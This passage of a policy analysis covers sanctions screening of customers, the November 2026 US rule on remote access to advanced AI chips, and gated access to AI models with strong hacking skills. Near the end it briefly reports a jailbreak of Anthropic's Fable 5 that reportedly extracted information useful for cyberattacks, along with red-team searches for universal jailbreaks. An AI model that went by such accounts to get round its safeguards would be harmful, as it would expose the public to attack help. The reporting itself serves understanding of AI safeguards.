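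Nothing in Commerce's later plans suggests that it will revive the proposal. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (September 2025) includes a cloud computing rule among its highlights, but that rule belongs to a programme on technology from foreign adversaries, so it would presumably restrict foreign cloud services rather than identify customers of American ones. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a summary of a 2026 agenda, doesn't list the proposal among either planned or withdrawn rules. The three BIS priorities in the Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for 2026 concern AI exports, copper tariffs and drones. These documents are selective, so they don't prove that Commerce has abandoned the idea.

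### Finding the owner behind a company

People on a sanctions list can avoid a name check by buying through a company. Under OFAC's 50 percent rule, a company counts as listed if listed persons together own 50% or more of it, directly or through other companies, even if its own name appears on no list. For example, an American cloud provider may not serve an AI start-up if one listed person owns 30% of it and another owns 20%.

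Indirect ownership can also count. If a listed person owns half of a holding company that owns half of the start-up, the start-up counts as listed because the holding company does, even though the person's indirect share is only a quarter. The rule is based on ownership, not control, so it doesn't cover a company whose listed owner cuts their stake to 49% but still runs it.

The 2024 proposal's 25% ownership threshold would have missed some companies covered by OFAC's 50 percent rule. If three listed people each own 20% of a company, their combined 60% puts it under OFAC's ban, but none of them reaches 25%. A provider following the proposal would have learned their names only if they also had substantial control. To apply the 50 percent rule properly, a provider has to ask about holdings much smaller than 25%.

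Customers can also lie, and there may be no reliable record to check them against. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants and emailed more than 3,700 company-formation firms in 182 countries, asking them to set up untraceable companies. In 48% of the replies they reported in 2012, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% it asked for none at all. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Congress later passed a law requiring companies to report their owners to the Treasury, but the Treasury exempted domestic companies in March 2025. A cloud provider that wants to know who owns a small American company still depends largely on what the company tells it.

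Export controls had no equivalent of the 50 percent rule until September 2025, when BIS issued its Affiliates Rule. The rule automatically extended the Entity List's restrictions to any entity at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed companies combined (BIS, 2025). BIS suspended it about six weeks later, on 10 November 2025, as part of an arrangement with China, though the suspension applied to all countries, according to Thompson Hine's *White House Announces One-Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025). BIS estimated that the suspension would save about 245 licence applications, according to Thomson Reuters' *BIS suspends 50% affiliate ownership rule*. That figure leaves out the larger job of tracing every customer's owners, which exporters would have had to do whether or not they applied for a licence.

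The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolonged it until 10 January 2027. Commerce expects to issue a final version of the rule within a year, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. For now, Entity List restrictions do not apply to a listed company's unlisted subsidiaries, whereas OFAC sanctions do apply to those of a sanctioned company. Some data centres must apply another test, based on where a customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

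### Nationality and location

A provider can estimate a customer's location from their IP address and check it against their telephone number and the country that issued their payment card. A VPN can hide a customer's location, but most customers have no reason to use one. None of this information reveals citizenship. A French engineer working in Ohio connects from an American IP address, pays with an American card and may have an American telephone number.

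Identity documents are of limited use for checking citizenship. A driving licence usually doesn't show it. A passport does, but a person with two can choose which to show, and roughly half of Americans have none. A rule that excludes all foreigners therefore requires every lawful customer to prove citizenship, including millions who have no passport, while a rule that excludes one country can avoid asking most customers for proof.

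The law also defines foreigners in several ways. Under the 2024 proposal, anyone in the United States counted as a US person, so a Chinese student in Boston would have needed no verification. The deemed-export rule uses a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), so it treats the same student as Chinese. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic required a licence for foreign nationals worldwide, according to IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, so it would have excluded the student's British classmates too. Latham & Watkins suggests that cloud companies preparing for tighter rules screen by geography and IP address.

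Nationality is even harder to check for business accounts. A bank or software company may have thousands of employees of many nationalities who all use a model through one account, and the cloud provider sees only the company's requests. The provider would have to ask the customer to check its own staff and certify the result.

### How software compares names

A sanctions list is a file of names, aliases, birth dates, addresses and passport numbers. The simplest screening software looks for identical names, so it misses a name spelled differently from the list. Names originally written in Arabic, Russian or Chinese often have several spellings, such as Gaddafi, Qaddafi and Kadafi. Better programs ignore capital letters, punctuation and endings such as "Ltd", then calculate how similar the customer's name and the listed name are, and raise an alert if the score exceeds a threshold.

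One common measure of how similar two names are counts the single-character changes that turn one into the other and divides by the length of the longer name. "Krimea" becomes "Crimea" with one change in six letters, so the two are 83% similar. Other programs compare how names sound. OFAC's own search tool combines measures of spelling and sound into a score from 0 to 100, but OFAC does not recommend a threshold. Each company has to choose its own, and OFAC may fine a company that chooses badly.

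Screening software can miss a sanctioned customer because of differences in capital letters and punctuation, as Apple's did. In February 2015 OFAC added a Slovenian software company, SIS d.o.o., and its director and majority owner, Savo Stjepanović, to its list under its sanctions on drug traffickers. SIS sold apps in Apple's App Store under the account name "SIS DOO", which Apple's software did not match to the listed name. The two names are only 40% similar if a program counts differences in capital letters and full stops. Apple also missed Stjepanović, who was an account administrator, because it screened the people named as developers on accounts but not every administrator. It found the problem two years later, after improving its software. According to OFAC, Apple made 47 payments connected with the blocked apps and collected about $1.15 million from customers who downloaded them. Apple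 reported itself and settled in November 2019 for $466,912.

Amazon's settlement followed in July 2020, for $134,523. Between 2011 and 2018, Amazon had taken orders from people in Crimea, Iran and Syria, and from people who worked at sanctioned countries' embassies elsewhere. Its software had not flagged addresses containing "Krimea" or "Yalta", a city in Crimea, or addresses that mentioned an Iranian embassy. A looser spelling threshold might have caught "Krimea", but catching the others would have required a list of place names and a decision to screen for embassies. In several hundred cases, the software also missed people on sanctions lists even though customers had spelled their names and addresses correctly, which suggests that it malfunctioned.

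Amazon paid half the value of the transactions in its case, which came to about $269,000, although the legal maximum was more than $1 billion. Apple's maximum was about $74 million. OFAC reserves the largest penalties for worse conduct and for companies that don't report their own violations. The expected penalty *pF* in the earlier calculation can therefore be much smaller than it would be at the legal maximum, at least for a company that makes an honest mistake and reports it.

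Loose matching can flag people who aren't on a sanctions list. TransUnion, an American credit bureau, sold businesses a service that marked consumers as possible matches to OFAC's list after comparing only first and last names. A car dealer refused to sell to one of them, Sergio Ramirez, in 2011. He led a class action covering 8,185 people whom TransUnion had flagged over about seven months, and the case reached the Supreme Court in 2021. Comparing birth dates, which credit bureaus generally hold, would probably have cleared most of these people.

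### Why most alerts are false

Suppose 1,000,000 people apply for accounts and 100 of them are prohibited. The screening software catches 99% of the prohibited applicants and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It raises 99 true alerts and 9,999 false ones, so only about one alert in 102 is real. Even software that is accurate by ordinary standards produces mostly false alerts when lawful applicants outnumber prohibited ones so heavily.

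In general, if *b* is the share of applicants who are prohibited, *s* the share of those whom the software catches and *f* the share of lawful applicants it wrongly flags, the share of alerts that are real is

*sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

The next table changes one number at a time.

| Case, with 1,000,000 applicants | True alerts | False alerts | Real alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 prohibited, 99% caught, 1% of others flagged | 99 | 9,999 | 1 in 102 |
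| 5% of others flagged | 99 | 49,995 | 1 in 506 |
| 0.1% of others flagged | 99 | 1,000 | 1 in 11 |
| 1,000 prohibited | 990 | 9,990 | 1 in 11 |
| 10 prohibited | 10 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,011 |
| Half of the prohibited use another person's identity | about 50 | 9,999 | 1 in 203 |

Catching the last 1% of prohibited applicants would barely change how likely an alert is to be real. Cutting wrong flags from 1% to 0.1% makes each alert about nine times as likely to be real, and a company can often do this by comparing birth dates and countries as well as names. Better matching doesn't help with the case in the last row, because the borrowed name isn't on any list.

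If a reviewer costs $60 an hour and needs ten minutes for a first look at each alert, a first look at the 10,098 alerts in the first row would cost about $101,000. If that settles all but 500 of the false alerts, reviewers must examine those 500 and the 99 real ones more closely. At perhaps two hours each, this adds about $72,000. The total is about $173,000, or $1,750 for each prohibited applicant found and 17 cents for each application.

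A company could avoid this expense by refusing everyone the software flags, but it would then lose 9,999 lawful customers. At a margin of $200 each, that would cost about $2 million, so the company does better to pay for the review. At $5 each, it would cost only about $50,000, so the company does better to refuse them all. With these figures, the two options cost the same at a margin of about $17. People who use a free or cheap AI service are therefore the most likely to lose access after a false match without anyone reviewing their case.

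Reviewers also make mistakes. If they clear 5% of the prohibited applicants and refuse 2% of the lawful ones, the company refuses 94 prohibited people and 200 lawful ones. About two-thirds of its refusals are then wrong, even though reviewers are right at least 95% of the time.

The company also has to repeat the screening, because both the lists and its customers change. It can save decisions so that the same customer does not raise the same alert every week, but it has to make sure that a customer it once cleared raises a new alert if OFAC later adds that person to a list. On the same assumptions, screening each account once at a consumer service with a billion accounts would take about 1,600 full-time reviewers for a year.

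Banks' own figures are similar. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks and wants lighter rules, published a survey of 19 of these banks. In 2017 they had reviewed about 16 million money-laundering alerts and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports, so about 96% of alerts led to no report. Law enforcement followed up about 4% of the median bank's reports. If that held across all the banks, about one alert in 600 led to an inquiry. The follow-up rate understates the value of the reports, since police can search them years later. Most of these alerts also concerned payment patterns rather than names. For sanctions alerts alone, consultants and software vendors usually estimate that more than 90% are false, but they seldom publish the data.

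### Whether the checks have worked

Sanctions screening imposes costs on the people and companies on the lists. The economists Daniel Ahn and Rodney Ludema compared Russian companies under Western sanctions after 2014 with similar companies that were not sanctioned. The sanctioned companies lost about a third of their revenue, more than half of their asset value and about a third of their employees relative to the others. Governments cooperating against Russia reported in March 2023 that they had frozen more than $58 billion belonging to sanctioned Russians. Both results depended on banks and suppliers following the lists. But neither separates the effect of screening from that of the sanctions themselves, and both concern large, well-known targets that are fairly easy to find.

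The checks have also failed for long periods without anyone noticing. In October 2024 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined the online bank Starling about £29 million. Starling had found in January 2023 that its software had been comparing customers with only a fraction of the British sanctions list since 2017. Like Apple and Amazon, it believed its screening system worked. A company that sees no alerts can't tell whether it has no prohibited customers or its software is broken, unless it tests the software with names that should trigger one. The FCA runs such tests itself, using invented data that include altered versions of listed names.

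Researchers have studied money-laundering checks for longer, and the checks appear nearly useless by the most common measure, the share of criminal money that authorities seize. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize less than 1% of the criminal money passing through the financial system, and probably about 0.2%. In 2020 the researcher Ronald Pol estimated that the whole policy affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances, and found that banks and other firms spent more than a hundred times as much on compliance as governments recovered.

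The share of criminal money seized does not measure deterrence. If a criminal keeps cash in a warehouse because banks ask questions, the rules have hindered that criminal, but the effect does not appear in seizure figures. The percentages are also unreliable because they depend on rough estimates of total criminal money. Michael Levi, Peter Reuter and Terence Halliday argued in 2018 that official reviews of national systems against money laundering collect too little usable data to show whether the systems work, which weakens confident claims of failure as well as success.

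Studies that look for an effect on crime itself report more favourable results, but on weaker evidence. In 2009 Joras Ferwerda compared 17 wealthy countries and found that those with stronger policies against money laundering tended to have less crime. The link was strongest for cooperation between countries. Countries that cooperate well on money laundering probably also have better police and courts, though, and the sample is too small to separate these influences.

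A study of Colombia by Pablo Slutzky, Mauricio Villamizar-Villegas and Tomás Williams has a better design, because it follows the same places before and after a change in the rules. When Colombia tightened its checks on banks in 2008, deposits fell in areas with a lot of drug trafficking, so the checks did push some money out of the banks. The affected banks then lent less in areas with little trafficking, and businesses there suffered. The study measured deposits and lending, and it does not establish that trafficking fell. This is probably the most useful evidence for anyone restricting AI models, because checks at an intermediary can change where prohibited customers go and harm lawful customers, whether or not the crime declines.

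### Applying this to AI accounts

A company that sells access to AI models can copy several of these practices cheaply. It can screen everyone with a role in an account, including administrators and billing contacts, which would have caught Stjepanović. It can standardise names before comparing them, screen existing customers again on the day a list changes, and regularly test its software with altered names. It can also check users' locations, but these checks can wrongly block lawful users. In 2019, the code-hosting site GitHub cut lawful users in Iran off from some services when it applied US sanctions.

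Other parts of the banking system have no counterpart in AI. A bank can check both the sender and the recipient of a payment, but an AI company can check only the account that sends a request. When a bank finds a sanctioned customer, it freezes the customer's money. An AI company can close the account, but the customer loses little more than the time it takes to open another, perhaps in somebody else's name or through a dealer in fraudulent accounts. Money launderers usually need an account for months, which gives the bank time to notice them. Someone who wants a working exploit may need a model for one afternoon, so checks made after the account opens are less useful.

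Sanctions lists are poorly suited to preventing AI misuse. OFAC lists people the government has already identified, and a criminal who intends to use a model to break into a hospital's computers is probably not among them. Screening can enforce a rule that bars named people from a service, but it gives almost no information about which of the remaining customers are dangerous. AI companies, unlike banks, can look for signs of danger in what customers ask for, but alerts about requests have the same base-rate problem as alerts about names.

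Screening is much more practical when few people apply. Suppose 5,000 organisations ask for access to a restricted model and five of them are prohibited. With the same software as before, the company gets about five true alerts and 50 false ones, and each applicant is worth enough to justify hours of work on its owners, staff and reasons for applying. Full identity checks therefore make most sense for a small number of dangerous capabilities. For a mass-market chatbot, a company can screen names, locations and payments automatically at modest cost, but if a government required full checks on every user, most of the money would go to clearing lawful customers.

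## Restricting rented computing power

A company that can't buy an advanced AI chip can often rent one. The United States has required licences for sales of such chips to China since October 2022, but a Chinese company could generally pay a data centre in another country for time on the same chips. iFlyTek, a Chinese speech-recognition company on the Entity List, used Nvidia's A100 chips this way through cloud providers and other third parties, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*. To stop this, the US government had to impose a duty on companies that run data centres abroad, and it was not clear that export law applied to them.

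### Whether renting a chip is an export

Export controls apply to things that cross a border or change hands abroad, but when an engineer in Shanghai rents a chip in Osaka, the chip stays in Osaka. BIS addressed cloud computing in advisory opinions, which answer one company's query but which the whole industry reads as policy. In January 2009 it concluded that supplying computing capacity through a cloud was not subject to the export regulations. In January 2011 it concluded that a cloud provider did not make a deemed export when one of its foreign administrators came across a customer's controlled data, because the provider was not the exporter of that data.

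BIS reaffirmed the 2009 position in 2014. It also took a similar view of software, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Foreigners could use a program on an American server without this counting as an export, as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

According to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, BIS warned in 2025 that giving access to advanced chips for training AI could require a licence if it might support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in China and certain other countries. A cloud company seldom learns enough about a commercial customer to know whether it needs a licence.

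The Remote Access Security Act would settle the question by letting BIS control foreigners' access to controlled items over the internet much as it controls transfers of the items themselves. The House of Representatives passed it on 12 January 2026 by 369 to 22. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, advised cloud companies to expect to verify customers and document individual transactions. The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to congress.wiki's *Remote Access Security Act*, and it appears to still be there. The Senate has its own version, S. 3519, but IAPS, a think tank that supports the Act, considers its definition of cloud infrastructure too narrow.

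### How the November 2026 rule passes the duty along

The Commerce Department's interim final rule took effect on 19 November, before the Senate had acted, and is open for public comment until 19 January 2027. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) makes the sale of a chip depend on who will rent it, but does not treat renting it out as an export.

Under the new section 744.24 of the export regulations, a company needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the company has "knowledge" that the data centre will provide a large amount of computing power to customers with headquarters, or an ultimate parent with headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. China, including Hong Kong, is the most important of these countries. The rule also covers servers that contain the chips. It applies to many chips made outside the United States, because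 American law already controls advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

Suppose a server maker sells 4,000 H200s, an advanced Nvidia chip, to the operator of a data centre in Japan. The operator leases them to a cloud company, and the cloud company rents 1,000 of them to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese firm. The duty would travel as follows:

1. The server maker asks the operator who will use the chips. If the Chinese firm is already part of the plan, the server maker needs a licence before it ships.
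2. The operator asks the cloud company, because the operator has no contract with the cloud company's customers.
3. The cloud company asks the subsidiary who owns it and traces the owners up to the Chinese parent. It is the only company in the chain that knows both the customer and the number of chips rented.
4. The answers go back up the chain as certificates, which the server maker keeps as evidence that it asked.

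A seller can't avoid the rule by not asking questions, because deliberate ignorance counts as "knowledge" under the export regulations. BIS also expects chip exporters and data centres to investigate direct and indirect ownership by people in the listed countries. Selling through a reseller doesn't avoid the rule either, because it covers indirect access.

If the Chinese firm becomes a customer a year after the sale, the server maker has done nothing wrong. The data centre's operator, or whoever else changes the servers' end use, needs the licence, even if it had no part in the original purchase. The export regulations already treat a change in an item's end use within a foreign country as a transfer of the item, so BIS can regulate the data centre's new business without claiming that remote access is an export.

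A chip that an American company buys and installs in Ohio never leaves the country, so section 744.24 apparently doesn't stop a data centre there from renting it to the same Chinese firm. The Remote Access Security Act could cover that case because it would regulate remote access itself.

### What the threshold means in chips

The licence requirement applies above 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 performs about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is

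989.5 × 16 = 15,832.

Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives 757.96, so a data centre crosses the threshold with its 758th H200. The other figures below use the same calculation and the makers' published speeds.

| Chip | TPP of one chip | Chips needed to cross the threshold | Servers of eight chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | about 5,000 | about 2,400 | 300 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 95 |
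| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | about 575 | 72 |
| Nvidia B200 | about 40,000 | about 300 | 38 |

A cluster of 758 H200s is large for a university but small for a leading AI developer. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on the H800, which calculates about as fast as the H200. A cluster just below the threshold could do that run in about five months. Running at a third of its rated speed, it would need nearly 13 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the level at which a 2025 US rule would have begun to control models. A Chinese company can therefore still train a useful model on rented chips without a licence, but not one of the largest models at a single site.

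The threshold measures capacity, not use. A customer that rents 5,000 H200s for one day crosses it, at least on a plain reading, even though it uses only 120,000 chip-hours, while a customer that rents 700 for a year uses 6.1 million chip-hours and stays below it. A limit on chip-hours would have tracked the size of a training run more closely. But a capacity limit is easier to apply when a seller has to decide whether to ship, because nobody yet knows how long the customer will rent the chips.

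According to Morrison Foerster, data centres count as one if their networks let them share resources, balance work and copy data as a unified whole. A cloud company that links its sites this way can't avoid the limit just by keeping each building below it. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider keeping the chips that serve Chinese customers apart from the rest. A Chinese firm could still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected providers. Training one model across them would be slow because the sites would exchange data over ordinary long-distance links, but the firm could run a finished model at every site or train several smaller ones.

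### Parents, existing customers and model weights

The ultimate-parent test depends on where the company at the top of the chain has its headquarters, whereas OFAC's 50 percent rule depends on the combined shares of listed owners. A Chinese company's wholly owned subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese, and so does that subsidiary's own subsidiary in Brazil. The founders' nationality doesn't matter. A Chinese start-up that moved its headquarters to Singapore and had no parent elsewhere would seem to fall outside the test, unless officials decided that the move was a sham.

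Data centres that were already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence, which gives them until 17 February 2027. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". BIS reviews the applications case by case. For a company that buys new chips every year, losing its supply could be worse than a fine. BIS may also be avoiding a weak legal case, because many of these data centres could have relied on BIS's own opinions about cloud services when they took on Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster thinks several of BIS's assertions about such earlier arrangements can be contested.

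The rule also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration introduced and BIS never enforced. The repeal removes export classification 4E091, which covered the weights of the most capable closed models. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) described this control when BIS created it. The United States removed its specific control on trained models on the same day that it tightened control of the chips used to train them. A Chinese firm that trains a model on 700 rented chips can download the weights.

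### Five countries and Megaspeed

Chinese companies can also get chips by diversion, in which a buyer in a third country orders them and sends them on to China. This was illegal long before November. Officials have trouble detecting it because the paperwork shows an ordinary sale to a country such as Malaysia.

The November rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries. Buyers with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports, which are due monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exemption covers only the shipping licence, so an American cloud company in Malaysia still needs a licence under section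 744.24 to rent 1,000 H200s to a Chinese firm.

The best-known case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of passing Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned a week before the rule appeared, after admitting a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. Dille (2026) called the rule the first policy response to the scandal in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*.

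The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* called the rule "long-awaited", so the scandal probably affected its timing more than its content. In its press release, BIS took the unusual step of describing the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. BIS must still interpret the rule and handle the licence applications.

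### What a provider can learn without reading the customer's work

To apply most of the rule, a provider needs to know only the customer's parent company and how many chips the customer rents. It learns the first from identity checks and the second from its own billing records. It doesn't have to look at what the customer is computing.

BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", which are programs that choose which products or videos to show a user, because it sees less danger in them than in advanced AI models. To apply this exception, a provider has to know what kind of work the customer is doing.

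As Heim and colleagues found, billing and technical data would probably reveal how much computation a very large job used and whether it was training a model or running one. The amount comes from a simple formula:

*C* = *N* × *t* × *r* × *u*,

where *N* is the number of chips, *t* the time in seconds, *r* the rated speed of one chip and *u* the share of that speed that the job achieves. For 758 H200s running for 90 days at a third of their rated speed, *C* is about 2 × 10²⁴ operations. The provider knows *N*, *t* and *r*, but it can only estimate *u*. If *u* could be anywhere between a quarter and a half, the answer is uncertain by a factor of two. That is precise enough to tell a small training run from a very large one.

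A provider can also look for patterns in how the hardware behaves. When a company trains a large model, the chips constantly exchange data and work at a steady pace for weeks. When it runs a finished model for users, the chips work in smaller groups, and the load varies with the time of day.

These signs are less helpful for the recommender exception, because recommendation systems both need training and serve users at busy times. Some newer training methods make the signs even less clear, since the model produces huge numbers of answers and then learns from them. A dishonest customer could also vary its load on purpose, although this wastes chip time it is paying for.

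A Chinese social media company might develop both recommendation systems and language models, and it could switch the same rented chips from one to the other overnight. Unless the provider inspects the code or data, it has to rely largely on the customer's word. The provider could ask the customer to certify that it will use the chips only for recommendation work. It could also reserve a right to audit and could investigate sharp changes in usage. Customers may resist audits because their code may be their most valuable asset.

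### Selling chips to China with conditions

Ten months before the November rule, BIS had made it easier to sell some advanced chips to China itself. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials review certain licence applications case by case instead of presuming they will refuse them. The change covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed, and BIS names the H200 and the MI325X as examples.

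To qualify, the exporter must certify that sales to China won't delay American orders. The total computing power it ships there in each product may not exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers. An independent American laboratory has to test the chips. Several other conditions concern the people who will use them:

- The exporter describes how the Chinese buyer will check its own customers and keep out military users, weapons programmes and parties on the Entity List.
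- It lists the intended remote users in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, and those whose ultimate parent is there.
- If the buyer rents out the chips, it may not pass on the weights of a model trained on them to anyone missing from the licence unless BIS agrees.
- Prohibited users may not get remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips.

These conditions make a Chinese cloud company responsible for keeping the Chinese military off its machines. The company would find it hard to refuse a request from its own government, and American officials would struggle to find out if it had agreed to one. BIS promises to check the certifications routinely, but its most practical sanction against a company in China would be to refuse later licences. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year and estimated the extra paperwork at 28.3 hours in total, or about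 17 minutes each. That might be enough time to fill in a form, but tracing every remote user to an ultimate parent would take far longer.

The January and November rules fit together awkwardly. A Chinese company that wants to install H200s in Shanghai can get a case-by-case review. If it wants to install them in its own building in Malaysia, officials presume refusal under the January policy. If it wants to rent 1,000 of them from a Malaysian data centre, the November rule provides for case-by-case review. Concern about what the company will train does not obviously justify treating its building in Malaysia most harshly, since American officials could probably inspect it more easily than one in Shanghai.

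### The case for the rule and the objections

The main argument for the rule is that sales and rentals should be treated consistently. A model trained on rented chips is as capable as one trained on chips the developer owns, so banning sales while allowing unlimited rental would mostly have inconvenienced developers. BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of the existing ones and warns that large clusters could help foreign states develop weapons or carry out cyber-espionage. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, welcomed the closing of loopholes that China had been "exploiting for years".

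Opponents can reply that renting is safer than selling because an operator can cut off a customer, while nobody can recall a chip that has reached China. This argument is much stronger for running models than for training them, because a customer that has finished training can copy the weights to its own computers and keep using the model after the operator closes its account.

American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* raises a different objection to the Remote Access Security Act and a related bill, that they would limit AI development in the United States as well as abroad. Chinese customers help pay for data centres that use American chips, and if they leave, some will spend the money on Chinese chips instead. The November rule reduces this loss by exempting recommender systems and smaller customers. Whether the exemptions are enough depends on how much computing power Chinese companies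 were renting above the threshold, and there are no good public figures on that.

Cloud companies also face the cost of tracing their customers' owners. This cost is minor for a large contract. At an assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour, a customer renting 758 H200s for a year would pay about $16.6 million, which justifies many hours of research into its parent company. Small customers become a problem if BIS adds together what all Chinese customers rent, as the word "aggregate" may imply. An operator near the limit would then need to identify the parent of each small customer too, and might find it cheaper to refuse anyone with an apparent Chinese connection. BIS could prevent much of this overcompliance by stating that customers below a certain size don't count towards the total.

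The five added countries have grounds to object that the rule favours American companies in their own markets. A Malaysian data centre firm must wait for a licence to buy chips that an American competitor there can import after filing a report. Some of these governments had also begun to act against diversion. Malaysia has required permits for exports of American AI chips since July 2025, and Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips. Washington can reply that American companies are much easier for it to audit and punish than foreign ones. But it could meet that concern by exempting any company, whatever its nationality, that accepted the same audits.

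The United States has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls. It abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule in 2025 after protests from industry and allied governments, so it may find these threats politically difficult to carry out. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry warned on 17 November of countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally. Chinese law already lets companies sue anyone who helps to carry out foreign measures that China considers discriminatory. A data centre operator with business in both countries could therefore be sued in China if it refuses a customer, or lose its supply of American chips if it accepts that customer.

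## Giving approved users a restricted model through cloud platforms

Developers of models with strong hacking skills have mostly refused everyone by default and admitted people who can show a good reason, whereas the limit on rented chips refuses only a few customers. Anthropic began doing this in April 2026 with Project Glasswing. OpenAI runs a similar programme, first called Trusted Access for Cyber and now called Daybreak. Each company had to decide which abilities to restrict, what everyone else would get, whom to admit and how to apply the same list of approved users on every cloud that sells the model.

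### Deciding what to restrict

Anthropic at first restricted access to an entire model, Claude Mythos Preview, which was its best at programming at the time. This meant the company didn't have to distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones, but it also kept the model from people who wanted it for ordinary programming.

In June Anthropic split the product into Fable 5, for everyone, and Mythos 5, for approved users. If Fable 5's classifiers flag a request that concerns hacking, biology or chemistry, or that looks like distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers), an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user sees a notice. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

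Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. For Fable 5, it diverted most questions about biology and chemistry, because the same skill can serve medicine and weapons, which makes harmful questions hard to separate from harmless ones. Without special training, Mythos 5 could predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. This ability helps people who design gene therapies, but it could also help somebody design a dangerous virus. Anthropic chose the broad rule to release Fable 5 sooner, and accepted that it would divert many harmless questions.

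Companies' published safety policies are little help in predicting how they will restrict access to their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria, many drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's policy scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and several relied on unmeasurable terms such as "severe". The scores don't measure how the companies behave in practice.

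The split also depends on the classifiers working. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos to everyone. A week later it released Fable 5 and said its safeguards were robust enough. It had some evidence for this, since outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that works on almost any forbidden request. But the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test.

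Amazon's researchers then reportedly used Fable 5 to extract information useful in cyberattacks. *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (Tauschek and Wong, 2026) says that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly alerted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials, and that the order to withdraw the models followed. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow, which may be true, but an attacker needs only one that works for the task at hand, so searching for universal jailbreaks is too easy a test of a model's safeguards.

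OpenAI lets approved users reduce how often a publicly available model refuses requests. It demonstrated this with a known flaw in React, software behind many websites. By default, GPT-5.5 declined to write an attack and offered a program that checks whether a site runs a vulnerable version. For an approved user, it built a vulnerable test server and wrote code to attack it. Users must switch the setting on, so their ordinary work still gets the standard safeguards.

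OpenAI has two levels of approval. Daybreak Blue covers defensive work such as analysing malware and checking patches, while Daybreak Red adds authorised attacks on a company's own systems. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but OpenAI requires Red for the same reduction on the stronger GPT-6.2 Astra. This seems sensible, since an applicant trusted with a weaker model hasn't necessarily shown that it can be trusted with a stronger one.

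### Choosing whom to admit

Glasswing started with eleven organisations besides Anthropic, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, and the security software companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use.

In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the project was adding about 150 organisations in over 15 countries, for a total of about 200. The new members included power, water and healthcare companies. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency reportedly got access too, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

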